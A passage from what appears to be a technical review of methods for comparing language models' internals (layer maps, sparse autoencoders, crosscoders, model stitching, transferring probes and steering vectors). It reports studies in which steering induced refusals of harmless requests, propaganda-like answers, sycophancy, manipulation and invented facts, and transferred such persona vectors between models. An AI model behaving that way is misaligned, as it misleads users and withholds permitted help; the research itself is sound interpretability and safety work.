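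They also tested whether a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property from activations, would work on B after being trained on A. They trained linear probes on A's activations to detect wrong answers to trivia questions, chose the layer whose probe worked best, and applied that probe to B's activations after mapping them into A's space. The score is the probability that the probe ranks a random wrong answer above a random right one, so 0.5 is chance. The table gives the range of scores over three groups of pairs, in which B is as deep as A, deeper, or shallower.

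| Method | Recall | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| MATCHA | 0.808–0.847 | 0.658–0.693 |
| Relative-depth layer map with the same kind of feature map | 0.686–0.757 | 0.646–0.664 |
| CKA-based layer map with the same kind of feature map | 0.544–0.634 | 0.549–0.597 |
| Relative depth with a separate linear map for each layer | 0.541–0.627 | 0.589–0.605 |
| Optimal transport | 0.030–0.041 | 0.639–0.652 |

MATCHA had the highest average score in every group, and its advantage was largest between families. The relative-depth rule came second overall, ahead of the layer map based on CKA, so a method can achieve most of the recall without learning which layers correspond.

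Optimal transport, in a version of Shah and Khosla's two-level method, failed almost completely on recall but came close to MATCHA on the probe. When Sudakov and colleagues chose the probe's layer again after the mapping, optimal transport had the best score in 9 pairs and MATCHA in 10. Recall depends on the whole activation, and optimal transport builds each predicted neuron by averaging others, which probably pulls all the predictions towards the middle of the space. A probe's score depends only on the order of the answers along a single direction, so it can stay high even when the map gets most other things wrong. A map's error or recall is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular finding will transfer.

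The probe scores are modest even for MATCHA, and measuring how much the transfer loses would also require the probe's score on its own model. The extra network in the feature map may not help here. MATCHA with only the matrix $W$ had the best score with the original probe in 11 pairs, compared with 9 for the full version.

### Bands of layers

On average, the learned layer maps follow the relative-depth line but spread each layer of A over a band of neighbouring layers in B. When the two models differ in depth, the line bends in the middle, which fits the uneven compression that Wolfram and Schein saw. Maps involving Gemma were less clear, and predictions to and from it were worse. Keeping only the largest weight in each row made retrieval worse on every measure, and the full map outperformed every version limited to a few layers. Sudakov and colleagues conclude that layers correspond many-to-many.

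Another possible explanation for at least part of the spread is that all layers share one feature map, so mixing layers is the only way to adjust the conversion to a particular layer. A method with a separate feature map for each layer might need less mixing. The single-layer version is also at a disadvantage because it was cut down from a map trained to mix layers. The relative-depth version, which used one layer from the start, reached a recall of about 0.7.

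The evidence that the correspondence varies with the prompt is mixed. Versions of MATCHA that learned a fixed layer map from the start had lower recall than the full version, whose map varies. But when Sudakov and colleagues trained the full version and then froze its layer map at the average over many prompts, the frozen map had the lowest prediction error of all methods in 21 pairs, compared with 15 for the varying map. The frozen map failed badly in some other pairs, such as predicting Gemma from Llama-3.1-8B, where its error was 22.9, against 7.4 for the varying map.

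### From a band of layers to a circuit

A layer map can reduce the number of heads a researcher has to test. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers with 24 heads each, or 672 heads. If a map connects the layer of a known head in another model to a band of five layers, 120 heads remain to be tested. But the map can't rank these heads, because it compares the residual stream after whole layers. Two layers can match because both still carry information that much earlier layers computed. The corresponding head may also lie outside the band. Trott found that the layer of corresponding heads can vary even between Pythia models that differ only in their random seed.

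The choice of token position can also hide a circuit. In the induction circuit, the previous-token head writes its record at "Lovelace", in the middle of the text. Wolfram and Schein, like Sudakov and colleagues, examined only the last token, where this record doesn't appear until the induction head has used it. Shah and Khosla averaged over all tokens, which dilutes anything that happens at only one of them.

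Interventions within each model can narrow the search further. Csordás and colleagues removed one layer's contribution from the input of each later layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layer's output changed at subsequent tokens. Only a few pairs of layers showed a strong effect, and some of these were far apart. They interpret the pairs as mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. A researcher could look for similar pairs in a second model and use the layer map to check whether they lie at corresponding depths. The researcher would still have to patch individual heads to find which ones form the circuit.

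## Dictionaries of features shared by two models

Single neurons match poorly between language models partly because the residual stream can be rotated freely and partly because of superposition. When a network represents more features than it has neurons, each neuron helps represent several features, and there is no reason to expect another network to contain a neuron with the same mixture.

Suppose two models represent the same three features, which respond to French text, computer code and dates. Model A has only two neurons, so it represents the features as directions 120 degrees apart. Model B has three neurons, one for each feature.

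| Feature | Direction in A | Direction in B |
|---|---|---|
| French | (1, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |
| Code | (−0.5, 0.87) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Dates | (−0.5, −0.87) | (0, 0, 1) |

A's first neuron rises for French and falls for code and dates, and no neuron in B does that. No linear map turns A's three directions into B's either, because A's add up to zero, which any linear map preserves, and B's don't. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) similarly note in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* that SVCCA, a similarity measure based on canonical correlation analysis, is unaffected by linear transformations of a network's activations but is affected by differences in superposition.

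### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a list of feature strengths. It has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat a = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $a$ is the activation, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The code $f$ has one entry per feature, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction $d_i$ of feature $i$. Training minimises

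$$\|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term keeps the reconstruction $\hat a$ close to the activation, and the second pushes most entries of the code to zero. Many recent SAEs replace the second term with a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The directions form the dictionary, which usually has many more entries than the model has dimensions.

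For model A, the encoder can use the three directions as its rows. When French is present at strength 2, the activation is (2, 0), the encoder computes (2, −1, −1), and ReLU turns this into (2, 0, 0). An SAE for model B gives the same code. The two models now have comparable units, even though neither their neurons nor their activation spaces correspond.

This works because only one feature was active. If French and code are both present at strength 1, the same encoder gives A the code (0.5, 0.5, 0), half the true strengths. SAEs therefore rely on few features being active at once. They also rely on varied data because, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, training on reconstruction alone can't reliably separate two features that always occur together.

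### Matching features after training

The simplest way to compare models with SAEs is to train one per model and look for pairs of features that respond to the same text. Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with existing SAEs for small Pythia, Gemma and Llama models. They ran each pair of models on the same web text (22,500 tokens for the Gemma models) and matched each feature in one SAE with the most correlated feature in the other.

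Many of these pairs were poor matches, so Lan and colleagues dropped those that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, those whose two features had no keyword in common among their five strongest tokens, and those in which several features were matched to the same partner. This usually left about 20% of the pairs. They then compared the decoder directions of the remaining features to see whether the features are arranged similarly in the two models.

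For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the SVCCA score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. The distances between features agreed much less well, with a correlation of 0.195, though random pairings scored almost exactly zero. The two arrangements of features are therefore linearly related but have rather different shapes. Both figures cover only the features that survived the filters, which favour pairs with similar meanings. Some sets of pairs had SVCCA scores as low as 0.03 even though their activity had a mean correlation of about 0.6.

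Some of the unmatched 80% may be features that both models have, because even SAEs trained on the same model can learn different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and just 30% of the features recurred. SAEs with the TopK rule varied more between seeds than those with the older sparsity penalty. Anyone who matches two models' SAEs therefore needs to know how well two SAEs of the same model match.

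Lan and colleagues' method also requires both models to use the same tokenizer, because it correlates features token by token. This rules out most comparisons between model families.

### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and colleagues, at Anthropic, proposed to train one dictionary on both models from the start. Their crosscoder computes a single code from the two activations and reconstructs both from it:

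$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^A_{\text{enc}}\,a^A + W^B_{\text{enc}}\,a^B + b), \qquad \hat a^A = W^A_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^A, \qquad \hat a^B = W^B_{\text{dec}}\,f + b^B$$

Each feature has one strength but two directions, $d_i^A$ and $d_i^B$, which can have different numbers of coordinates. The loss is

$$\|a^A - \hat a^A\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat a^B\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i\left(\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|\right)$$

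Adding the two lengths in the last term matters for finding differences between models. If both directions have length 1, a shared feature adds 2 to the penalty per unit of strength, the same as two separate features. If the penalty used the length of the two directions joined into one long vector, the shared feature would add only 1.41, and training could lower the penalty by merging features that don't belong together.

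The relative decoder norm measures which model a feature belongs to:

$$\mathcal{R}_i^A = \frac{\|d_i^A\|}{\|d_i^A\| + \|d_i^B\|}$$

It is near 1 if the feature helps reconstruct only A, near 0 if it helps reconstruct only B, and near 0.5 if it helps reconstruct both equally.

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and the base model that Anthropic finetuned to make it. The features fell into three clear clusters by relative norm. Four to five thousand were exclusive to each model, and the two models shared the rest. Most of the exclusive features had no obvious meaning.

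They also trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, and grouped the layers by the features they shared. The early layers of all three models formed one group and the late layers another, but the middle layers of the smallest model were grouped separately from those of the two larger models. Lindsey and colleagues think new kinds of representation may appear in the middle layers as models grow. This doesn't fit easily with Csordás and colleagues' view that a larger model spreads the same computation over more layers, although both results are preliminary and come from few models.

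### How a crosscoder differs from the shared response model

A crosscoder resembles the shared response model (SRM) for brain data. SRM approximates each person's data as $W_iS$, where $W_i$ is a map specific to that person and $S$ contains time courses shared across people. A crosscoder approximates each model's activations as $W_iF$ plus a constant, where $F$ contains the codes for many tokens, one per column. The simple version of SRM averages the contributions from each person's data to get the shared response, and a crosscoder similarly sums the two models' contributions before applying ReLU. Both methods require inputs that are matched across people or models.

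Crosscoders and the shared response model (SRM) differ in the size and sparsity of the shared part. Chen and colleagues used SRM to describe 813 voxels with 50 time courses, all in use at every moment. The largest study of crosscoders across model families used 131,072 features for two models of width 4,096, with about 200 active per token. SRM requires its directions to be at right angles to each other, which is impossible with 32 times as many directions as dimensions.

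Sparsity also gives individual features a meaning that SRM's time courses lack. SRM fits equally well after any rotation of $S$, but rotating a sparse code would fill in its zeros, which the training objective doesn't allow. Sparsity still doesn't determine the dictionary completely, since dictionaries differ between seeds. Because its encoder has a threshold, a dictionary can also translate between the two-neuron and three-neuron models in the example, which SRM's linear maps can't do.

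### Universal dictionaries for vision models

A crosscoder's code depends on both models' activations, so a researcher has to run both to use it as intended. Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, avoided this by training each encoder to work alone. At every training step, they pick one model $i$ at random, encode its activations $A^{(i)}$ with its own encoder $\Psi^{(i)}$ and a TopK rule, and decode the result into every model's space:

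$$Z = \Psi^{(i)}(A^{(i)}), \qquad L = \sum_j \|A^{(j)} - Z D^{(j)}\|_F$$

$D^{(j)}$ is model $j$'s decoder. A feature can only achieve a low loss if its strength in one model predicts something about the other models.

They trained a dictionary of 6,144 features on the final layers of three image models: DinoV2, SigLIP and a vision transformer (ViT) trained to classify images. To see which models use a feature, they computed

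$$E_k = \frac{\sum_i p_{ik}\,\log(1/p_{ik})}{\log M}$$

where $M$ is the number of models and $p_{ik}$ is model $i$'s share of all the occasions on which feature $k$ is active. More than a thousand features were at the maximum of 1, meaning that all three models use them equally often. A second group peaked around 0.6. A feature that two of the three models use equally and the third never uses would score $\log 2/\log 3 = 0.63$.

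Features that the models use equally may still be active on different images. When a feature was active in DinoV2, it was active in all three models at the same place in the image only 27% of the time. The proportion was 34% for SigLIP and 33% for ViT. For roughly the hundred features that contribute most to the reconstruction, it was between 50% and 80%. Among features that were often active in all three models at once, how often this happened correlated strongly with how much the feature contributed to the reconstruction ($r = 0.89$). A few features were active almost only in DinoV2, including some for lines that converge towards a vanishing point.

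Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and found that only 23% to 38% of the universal features had a close counterpart in these SAEs. They conclude that joint training may reveal concepts that separate training misses. However, Paulo and Belrose's result suggests that two SAEs trained separately on the same model might not have agreed any better.

Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that such methods share only the numbering of the features, because each model keeps its own set of directions. They instead map each model's activations into a space of common size with a separate fixed random projection, then use one encoder, one shared set of directions and a private set for each model. The shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance in three image models, and adding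 the private ones raised this to 60%. However, the separate projections make the same concept point in unrelated directions for different models, so a large shared dictionary might reconstruct different models with different entries. An extra loss term discourages this by rewarding codes that agree across models. Keeping a separate set of directions for each model is hardly a defect for interpretability, since steering a model requires a direction in that model's own space.

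### Aligning text across tokenizers

In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) published the first crosscoder comparison of language models with different architectures. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek trained on the output of its larger R1 model. For each comparison, they collected 100 million pairs of activations from the models' middle layers, half on web pages and half on chatbot conversations.

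A pair of activations, one from each model, is useful only if both concern the same text, but one tokenizer may keep "1989" whole while another splits it into "198" and "9". The algorithm that pairs the activations therefore works through both token sequences together.

1. It compares the next token in each model. If the two spell the same text, it pairs their activations.
2. If they don't, it adds another token to whichever side has the shorter text, until both sides spell the same thing. Here it extends "198" to "198" plus "9".
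3. It pairs the activations at the last token on each side, in this case "1989" and "9".

The last token is a sensible choice because attention lets it draw on all the tokens before it. In a test on 1,000 texts, the algorithm reached the end of more than 99% of them for both pairs of models. It failed mostly on emoji, curly quotation marks and other special characters, and kept the pairs it had made before the failure.

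Llama and Qwen also differ in the magnitude of their activations. Jiralerspong and Bricken rescaled the activations so that both models counted about equally, and left out any with more than twice the median magnitude. Some of Qwen's were ten times the median, especially at the first token of a text.

### Setting features aside for each model

A standard crosscoder is poorly suited to finding differences between models. Its dictionary has a limited number of entries, so training favors features that reduce the error in both models over features that reduce it in only one. In the Llama–Qwen comparison, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still contributed something to Qwen.

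Jiralerspong and Bricken's Dedicated Feature Crosscoder (DFC) divides the dictionary in advance into shared features $I_S$ and exclusive features $I_A$ and $I_B$. The loss becomes

$$\|a^A - \hat a^A_{I_A \cup I_S}\|^2 + \|a^B - \hat a^B_{I_B \cup I_S}\|^2 + \alpha L_{\text{aux}}$$

where the subscripts show which features may contribute to each reconstruction, and $L_{\text{aux}}$ revives features that have stopped activating. A feature in $I_A$ neither reads from model B nor writes to it, so its relative norm is exactly 1. In the main experiments, each model had 5% of the dictionary to itself, or about 6,550 features. The division did not reduce the overall quality of the dictionary: both designs explained 81.7% of the variance.

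They first tested the DFC on artificial data with a known right answer. They drew 2,048 concepts as random directions in 256 dimensions, and made 51 exclusive to model A and 51 exclusive to model B. Each data point was a sum of a few active concepts. They applied a random linear transformation and a shift to model B's concepts to imitate the different coordinates of another architecture. The DFC recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, especially when the dictionary had fewer entries than there were concepts. All the designs learned exclusive concepts later than shared ones, but the delay was shorter for the DFC.

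The drawback was a higher rate of false positives, which were either shared concepts labelled as exclusive or features that matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this because they want to screen new models for dangerous behaviour, where missing something is worse than checking it needlessly. False positives are a bigger problem when the goal is to measure how much two models have in common.

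### The exclusive features of real models

Qwen's part of the dictionary contained a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Qwen normally refuses to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. Strengthening the feature made it write something close to propaganda, and reversing the feature made its answer more truthful. A feature in Llama's part made Llama assert American superiority. Across 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect on the model whose part of the dictionary contained it and almost none on the other.

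GPT-OSS-20B unexpectedly had a feature that controlled refusals on copyright grounds. Strengthening it made the model refuse to explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Reversing it stopped the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reproducing the copyrighted work. The DeepSeek model also had a CCP feature, but this is a weak replication because that model is derived from Qwen.

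Other findings depended on the size of the exclusive parts and the random seed:

| Feature | Standard crosscoder | DFC, 1% | DFC, 3% | DFC, 5% (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment | found | found | found | 3 of 3 |
| American exceptionalism | – | found | found | 2 of 3 |
| Chinese lending abroad | – | – | found | 2 of 3 |
| Taiwan | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
| Hong Kong | – | – | – | 2 of 3 |
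| Origins of COVID-19 | – | – | – | 1 of 3 |

The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so a search of the top 1,000 features would have missed it.

To measure exclusivity independently of the dictionary, Jiralerspong and Bricken trained a direct linear map between the two models, used it to transfer each feature, and steered both models with that feature. Claude Opus 4.1 then rated how similar the effects were, with 5 meaning that nothing carried over. The DFC's exclusive features scored 5 more often than the standard crosscoder's.

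A top score of 5 doesn't mean that the other model lacks the concept. A random sample of features with that score included hiking trails and severe winter weather for Llama, and leap years and the Django web framework for Qwen. In one worked example, a feature made Llama talk about floating islands, while its transferred version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user", probably because the linear map had failed. Jiralerspong and Bricken claim only that the direction is exclusive, since the other model may represent the same concept differently.

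Many of the exclusive features look like false positives. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as potentially important, and most of these concerned general safety topics. Both models had supposedly exclusive features for hacking instructions, violence and attempts to bypass safety training, and both refuse such requests in similar ways. The design makes false positives likely because nothing in the loss stops a feature in $I_A$ from learning a concept that B also has, and training encourages the use of all 6,550 places, however many real differences there are. Lindsey and colleagues let the number of exclusive features vary when they compared Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, and found that less than 0.5% of the dictionary was exclusive to each model.

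A control could show how many exclusive features to expect by accident. *ChronoLens* (2026) uses crosscoders to compare languages and historical periods. It trains a null crosscoder with the same data and settings, and accepts a result only if the real crosscoder has at least twice as many specific features as the null one. For two language models, a natural control would be to compare a model with a rotated copy of itself, since every exclusive feature would be false.

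### Translating a persona vector

Shared features should also make it possible to carry a finding across. Jiralerspong and Bricken tested this with persona vectors, which are steering vectors for character traits. They derived three in Llama without using the crosscoder: one for evil, one for hallucination and one for sycophancy. To translate a vector $v^A$, they took the ten shared features whose Llama directions were closest to it and averaged the corresponding Qwen directions:

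$$v^B = \frac{\sum_{i} w_i\, d_i^B}{\sum_{i} w_i}, \qquad w_i = \cos(d_i^A, v^A)$$

They then rescaled $v^B$ to the length of $v^A$.

No single feature in the dictionary closely matched a persona vector. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, between the sycophancy vector and a feature for emotional first-person language. Even so, the translated vectors made Qwen flatter the user and invent Nobel Prize winners, much as the originals did in Llama. The evil vector had somewhat different effects in the two models, making Llama's answers nihilistic and Qwen's manipulative.

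The evidence consists of sample responses, without scores or a comparison with ten randomly chosen shared features. Some of the features behind the hallucination vector look incidental, such as those for corporate language and colons in structured data. The experiment shows that the dictionary can transfer a behaviour between models in broad terms, but it does not measure how much is lost or whether the dictionary does better than the simpler linear maps.

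### Attaching new models to a finished dictionary

Training a new crosscoder for every pair of models would mean labelling new features each time. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) built one dictionary of 32,768 features for four models of about a billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, OLMo and Gemma families. They aligned the four tokenizers with an extended version of Jiralerspong and Bricken's algorithm.

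Each model has its own encoder and decoder. For half of the training steps, on average, all four choose the active features together:

$$I = \mathrm{TopK}\left(\sum_m \frac{a_m}{\|a_m\|}\right)$$

where $a_m$ is model $m$'s code before selection. The division by length matters because the typical size of activations differs by a factor of about a thousand between the models. Without it, Gemma supplied 93% of the total. For the other half, a single random model chooses the features for everyone, so that each encoder learns to work alone. Every decoder must reconstruct its own model from that model's code, and also from each of the other models' codes.

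| Method | Variance explained | Prediction quality kept |
|---|---|---|
| Separate SAE for each model | 0.831 | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.957 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 0.925 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 0.882 |

The last column shows how well the model predicts when the reconstruction replaces the real activation. A score of 1 means that predictions are as good as before, and 0 means that they are no better than with an average activation. Most of the crosscoder's shortfall was on Gemma. Ognev and colleagues implemented the two rival methods themselves, so the ranking may partly reflect how well they tuned each one.

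The comparison with features matched after training is more informative. Features in the shared dictionary correlated 1.8 times as strongly between models as those of separately trained SAEs. For a typical feature and pair of models, 37 of the 50 tokens that activated the feature most strongly were the same in both models, compared with 15 for separate SAEs. Part of this agreement results directly from the training requirement to reconstruct other models. Removing that requirement in a smaller experiment lowered the typical correlation from 0.87 to 0.70. The results also depend on how agreement is measured. An earlier method called SPARC beat SharedSAE when features were selected jointly for all models, but did worse when they were selected separately for each model.

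Ognev and colleagues add a new model by freezing the dictionary and training only an encoder and a decoder for that model. The dictionary explained as much variance as the model's own SAE for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and for Hunyuan-1.8B, which comes from a laboratory that had no model in the original four. For Qwen3.5-2B, in which three out of four blocks use a different kind of attention, it explained 97% as much. The features they checked responded to the same contexts in the new models as in the original ones, so their existing descriptions still applied.

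However, a frozen dictionary has no feature for a concept that none of the earlier models had. If the concept is rare, its absence would barely lower the variance explained, yet somebody screening a new model may want to find exactly these features. In addition, only 10.6% of the automatic descriptions identified their feature clearly enough to pass Ognev and colleagues' threshold.

### Shared features with different effects

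A dictionary learns when a feature is active, but two models can do different things with the same information. Lindsey and colleagues saw a possible sign of this in Claude 3 Sonnet. Almost all the shared features pointed in nearly the same direction before and after finetuning, but for a few thousand, the two directions were barely correlated or even opposed. They suspect that the finetuned model uses these concepts in a new way. This comparison isn't possible between unrelated models, because their feature directions lie in different spaces.

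Ognev and colleagues instead measured the effects of steering features in four models. A feature description that was clear and specific for one model was nearly always clear and specific for the others, with correlations of about 0.9. Scores for how well the description predicted the effect of steering the feature were less correlated between models, at only 0.37 to 0.46 depending on how they chose the description. Steering the same feature generally pushed all four models towards the same concept, though features that detect a single token never had this effect.

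A description of what a shared feature responds to in Llama will often hold for Qwen, but a claim about what the feature causes must be tested with a new intervention in Qwen. Researchers have begun to extend shared dictionaries to whole circuits, which also requires knowing which features each feature acts on.

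## Carrying probes and steering vectors from one model to another

Researchers can test whether two models use a feature in the same way by taking an activation or a single direction from one model, converting it with a feature map, and inserting the result into the other model as it runs. If the second model behaves as predicted, the intervention provides evidence for the match beyond correlated activity.

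### Model stitching

Lenc and Vedaldi (2015), in *Understanding Image Representations by Measuring Their Equivariance and Equivalence*, joined the lower layers of one image classifier to the upper layers of another with a trained linear layer. Lenc and Vedaldi used networks of different designs and networks trained on different collections of photographs, according to a history of the method in *NinaXander* (Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026). Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021) revived the technique in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, mostly using networks of the same design that differed in random seed, width, amount of training or training objective.

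A stitched model runs in three steps:

1. The first layers of model A process the input.
2. A trained map, the stitch, converts A's activation into B's space.
3. The remaining layers of model B process the converted activation and produce the output.

Researchers train only the stitch and keep both models' weights fixed. A stitched model that performs well is better evidence of a match than a high similarity score. If B's later layers depend on information about dogs' bodies but receive only a correlated signal for fur, B will make errors that the experimenter can count.

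This evidence is weaker when the stitch is more complex, though. A stitch trained to reduce the stitched model's errors can learn to turn A's activations into anything that makes B give the right answer, including activations that B never produces by itself. *Model Alignment Search* (Grant, 2025) cites earlier work that successfully stitched together networks trained on notably different tasks. *Revisiting Model Stitching In the Foundation Model Era* (2026) reports that a small nonlinear stitch generally performs better than a linear one, but some of that advantage may come from computation in the stitch itself. Training the stitch to reproduce B's own activations, without reference to any task, removes part of the problem.

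### Stitching small language models to large ones

Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, took this second approach. For each pair of models from the same family, they trained two affine maps (a matrix plus a fixed offset), one in each direction. The training objective penalised errors in each direction and after a round trip, so that the two maps would roughly undo each other. They fixed a layer in the smaller model and paired it with the layer of the larger model whose activations had the highest SVCCA score with its own.

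The table gives the prediction loss on web text, where lower is better.

| Models (layer) | Small alone | Large alone | Small into large | Large into small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M (3) and 160M (4) | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small (6) and medium (10) | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma-2 2B (20) and 9B (33) | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

GPT-2 medium's later layers did almost exactly as well on converted activations as GPT-2 small does by itself. The small Gemma model feeding the large one did much worse than either alone. Its loss was 0.92 higher than the large model's, so it typically gave the correct next token about 40% of the probability that the large model did. No stitched model did better than the weaker of the two models it combined.

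### Two rules for moving a direction

Interpretability findings often consist of a single direction, which researchers can use as a probe or add to the activation as a steering vector. Moving the direction to another model requires a different rule for each use.

Suppose the forward map and the reverse map are

$$h_B \approx M h_A + b, \qquad h_A \approx N h_B + c$$

where $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the two models' activations on the same text. A steering vector $\delta$ moves A's activation from $h_A$ to $h_A + \delta$. The corresponding change in B is

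$$M(h_A + \delta) + b - (M h_A + b) = M\delta$$

The offset cancels, so the steering vector for B is $M\delta$.

A probe $w$ gives the score $w^\top h_A$. To compute this score from B's activation, one has to estimate A's activation first, which requires the reverse map:

$$w^\top h_A \approx w^\top (N h_B + c) = (N^\top w)^\top h_B + w^\top c$$

The probe for B is therefore $N^\top w$. The last term is the same for every text, so it shifts all scores equally and doesn't change their order.

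In an invented example, A has two coordinates and B has three. Whenever A's activation is $(a_1, a_2)$, B's is $(2a_1, a_2, a_2)$. The natural reverse map halves B's first coordinate to get $a_1$ and averages the other two to get $a_2$:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad N = \begin{pmatrix} 0.5 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Let the direction in A be (1, 1), both as a probe and as a steering vector.

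1. As a steering vector, it becomes $M\delta = (2, 1, 1)$. This is right, because when A moves from (0, 0) to (1, 1), B moves from (0, 0, 0) to (2, 1, 1).
2. As a probe, it becomes $N^\top w = (0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$. This is also right, because the score in B is then $a_1 + a_2$, the same as in A.
3. If a researcher used (2, 1, 1) as the probe, the score in B would be $4a_1 + 2a_2$. Take two texts with activations (1, 0) and (0, 1.5) in A. A's probe scores them 1 and 1.5, but the wrongly moved probe scores them 4 and 3 and so reverses their order.

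The rules differ because the map stretches some directions more than others. Where B's activations are larger, a steering vector has to grow to have the same effect, while a probe has to shrink to give the same score. If $M$ stretches nothing, because it is a rotation or places a narrow space inside a wider one without distortion, then $M^\top M = I$. The reverse map is $N = M^\top$, so $N^\top w = Mw$ and the two rules give the same result. For example, if B's activation were $(a_1, 0.6a_2, 0.8a_2)$, both rules would turn (1, 1) into (1, 0.6, 0.8). Researchers who use Procrustes alignment can therefore use either rule.

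A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs both rules, because its encoder consists of probes and its decoder of directions that it adds together. Chen, Merullo and colleagues transferred SAEs by replacing the encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ with $W_{\text{enc}}N$ and the decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ with $MW_{\text{dec}}$, and adjusting the offsets. The results were mediocre. An SAE that left 21% of the variance unexplained in Gemma-2 2B left 42% unexplained after transfer to the 9B model, partly because the transferred dictionary can only reach as many dimensions as the smaller model has. Transferred SAEs were still a good starting point for further training. In the Pythia pair, starting from one took 30% to 50% less computation to reach about 90% explained variance.

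### Steering Gemma into other languages

Single directions transferred better. Chen, Merullo and colleagues trained probes on Pythia 70M and found that they were about as accurate on the 160M model as probes trained on that model, on average over eight classification tasks. Probes built from a few SAE features also transferred on most tasks, but they transferred poorly on the tasks about programming languages and human languages.

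For steering, they used the two Gemma models and 20 European languages. Each steering vector was the average activation on text in the target language minus the average on English text. They applied it while the model answered 163 English prompts that didn't ask for another language, and counted the responses in that target language. The table shows six of the languages and the average over all 20.

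| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Czech | 42% | 2% | 55% | 0% |
| Average of 20 | 54% | 29% | 32% | 22% |

The German vectors transferred almost without loss in both directions, while the Czech vectors hardly transferred at all. The averages for the larger model make the transfer look better than it was, because gains in French, Italian, Dutch and Portuguese offset large losses in other languages. In those four languages, the transferred vectors worked well and the larger model's own vectors mostly failed. The larger model can evidently be steered into French, so something must have gone wrong with its own French vector.

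Languages that are common in web text tended to transfer better. The maps were also fitted on web text, which probably had too few examples of rarer languages to map them well. Brain alignment has the same weakness when the stimuli are too narrow. Chen, Merullo and colleagues also got weaker results for steering vectors that make a model follow formatting instructions. They suspect the cause is the special markers in chat prompts, which don't occur in web text.

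They also checked whether a transferred feature keeps its function. In GPT-2 small, they found a feature that effectively switches off a later attention head by making it attend to the start of the text. After the transfer to GPT-2 medium, the feature still had this effect on a later head. It also had the opposite effect in GPT-2 medium, which a test for only the expected effect would have missed. They could not explain this opposite effect.

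### The linear transferability hypothesis

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer an explanation for why such transfers work. They propose that models with the same tokenizer and training data draw on one universal set of features. Each model's activation is a linear projection of the active features onto a smaller space:

$$h_S = P_S^\top u + b_S, \qquad h_T = P_T^\top u + b_T$$

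Here $u$ is the combination of universal features that a text activates, and $S$ and $T$ are the source and target models. If each model's representation is a projection of $u$, an affine map should be able to convert the source's representation into the target's by recovering $u$ from $h_S$ and then projecting it into the target's space.

The first step isn't always possible, because a projection onto a smaller space loses information. For example, the two-neuron and three-neuron models for French, code and dates are both linear projections of the same three features, but no linear map takes the two-neuron model to the three-neuron one. The argument therefore supports an approximate map at best, especially from a small model to a large one.

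Bello and colleagues also compared SAE dictionaries for Gemma-2 2B and 9B, each with 16,384 features. They looked for a linear map that turns each direction in the larger model's dictionary into the direction with the same number in the smaller model's. The remaining error had a norm of about 114, far lower than for random matrices, which they count as strong evidence for such a map. But if every direction has length 1, as is usual for such dictionaries, the smaller model's dictionary has a norm of 128, so the map left about 79% of the squared length unexplained. Under the same assumption, two unrelated dictionaries of these sizes would give an error of about 113. The random matrices probably did worse only because their entries were larger. A poor fit is expected because nothing makes feature 300 in one SAE correspond to feature 300 in another.

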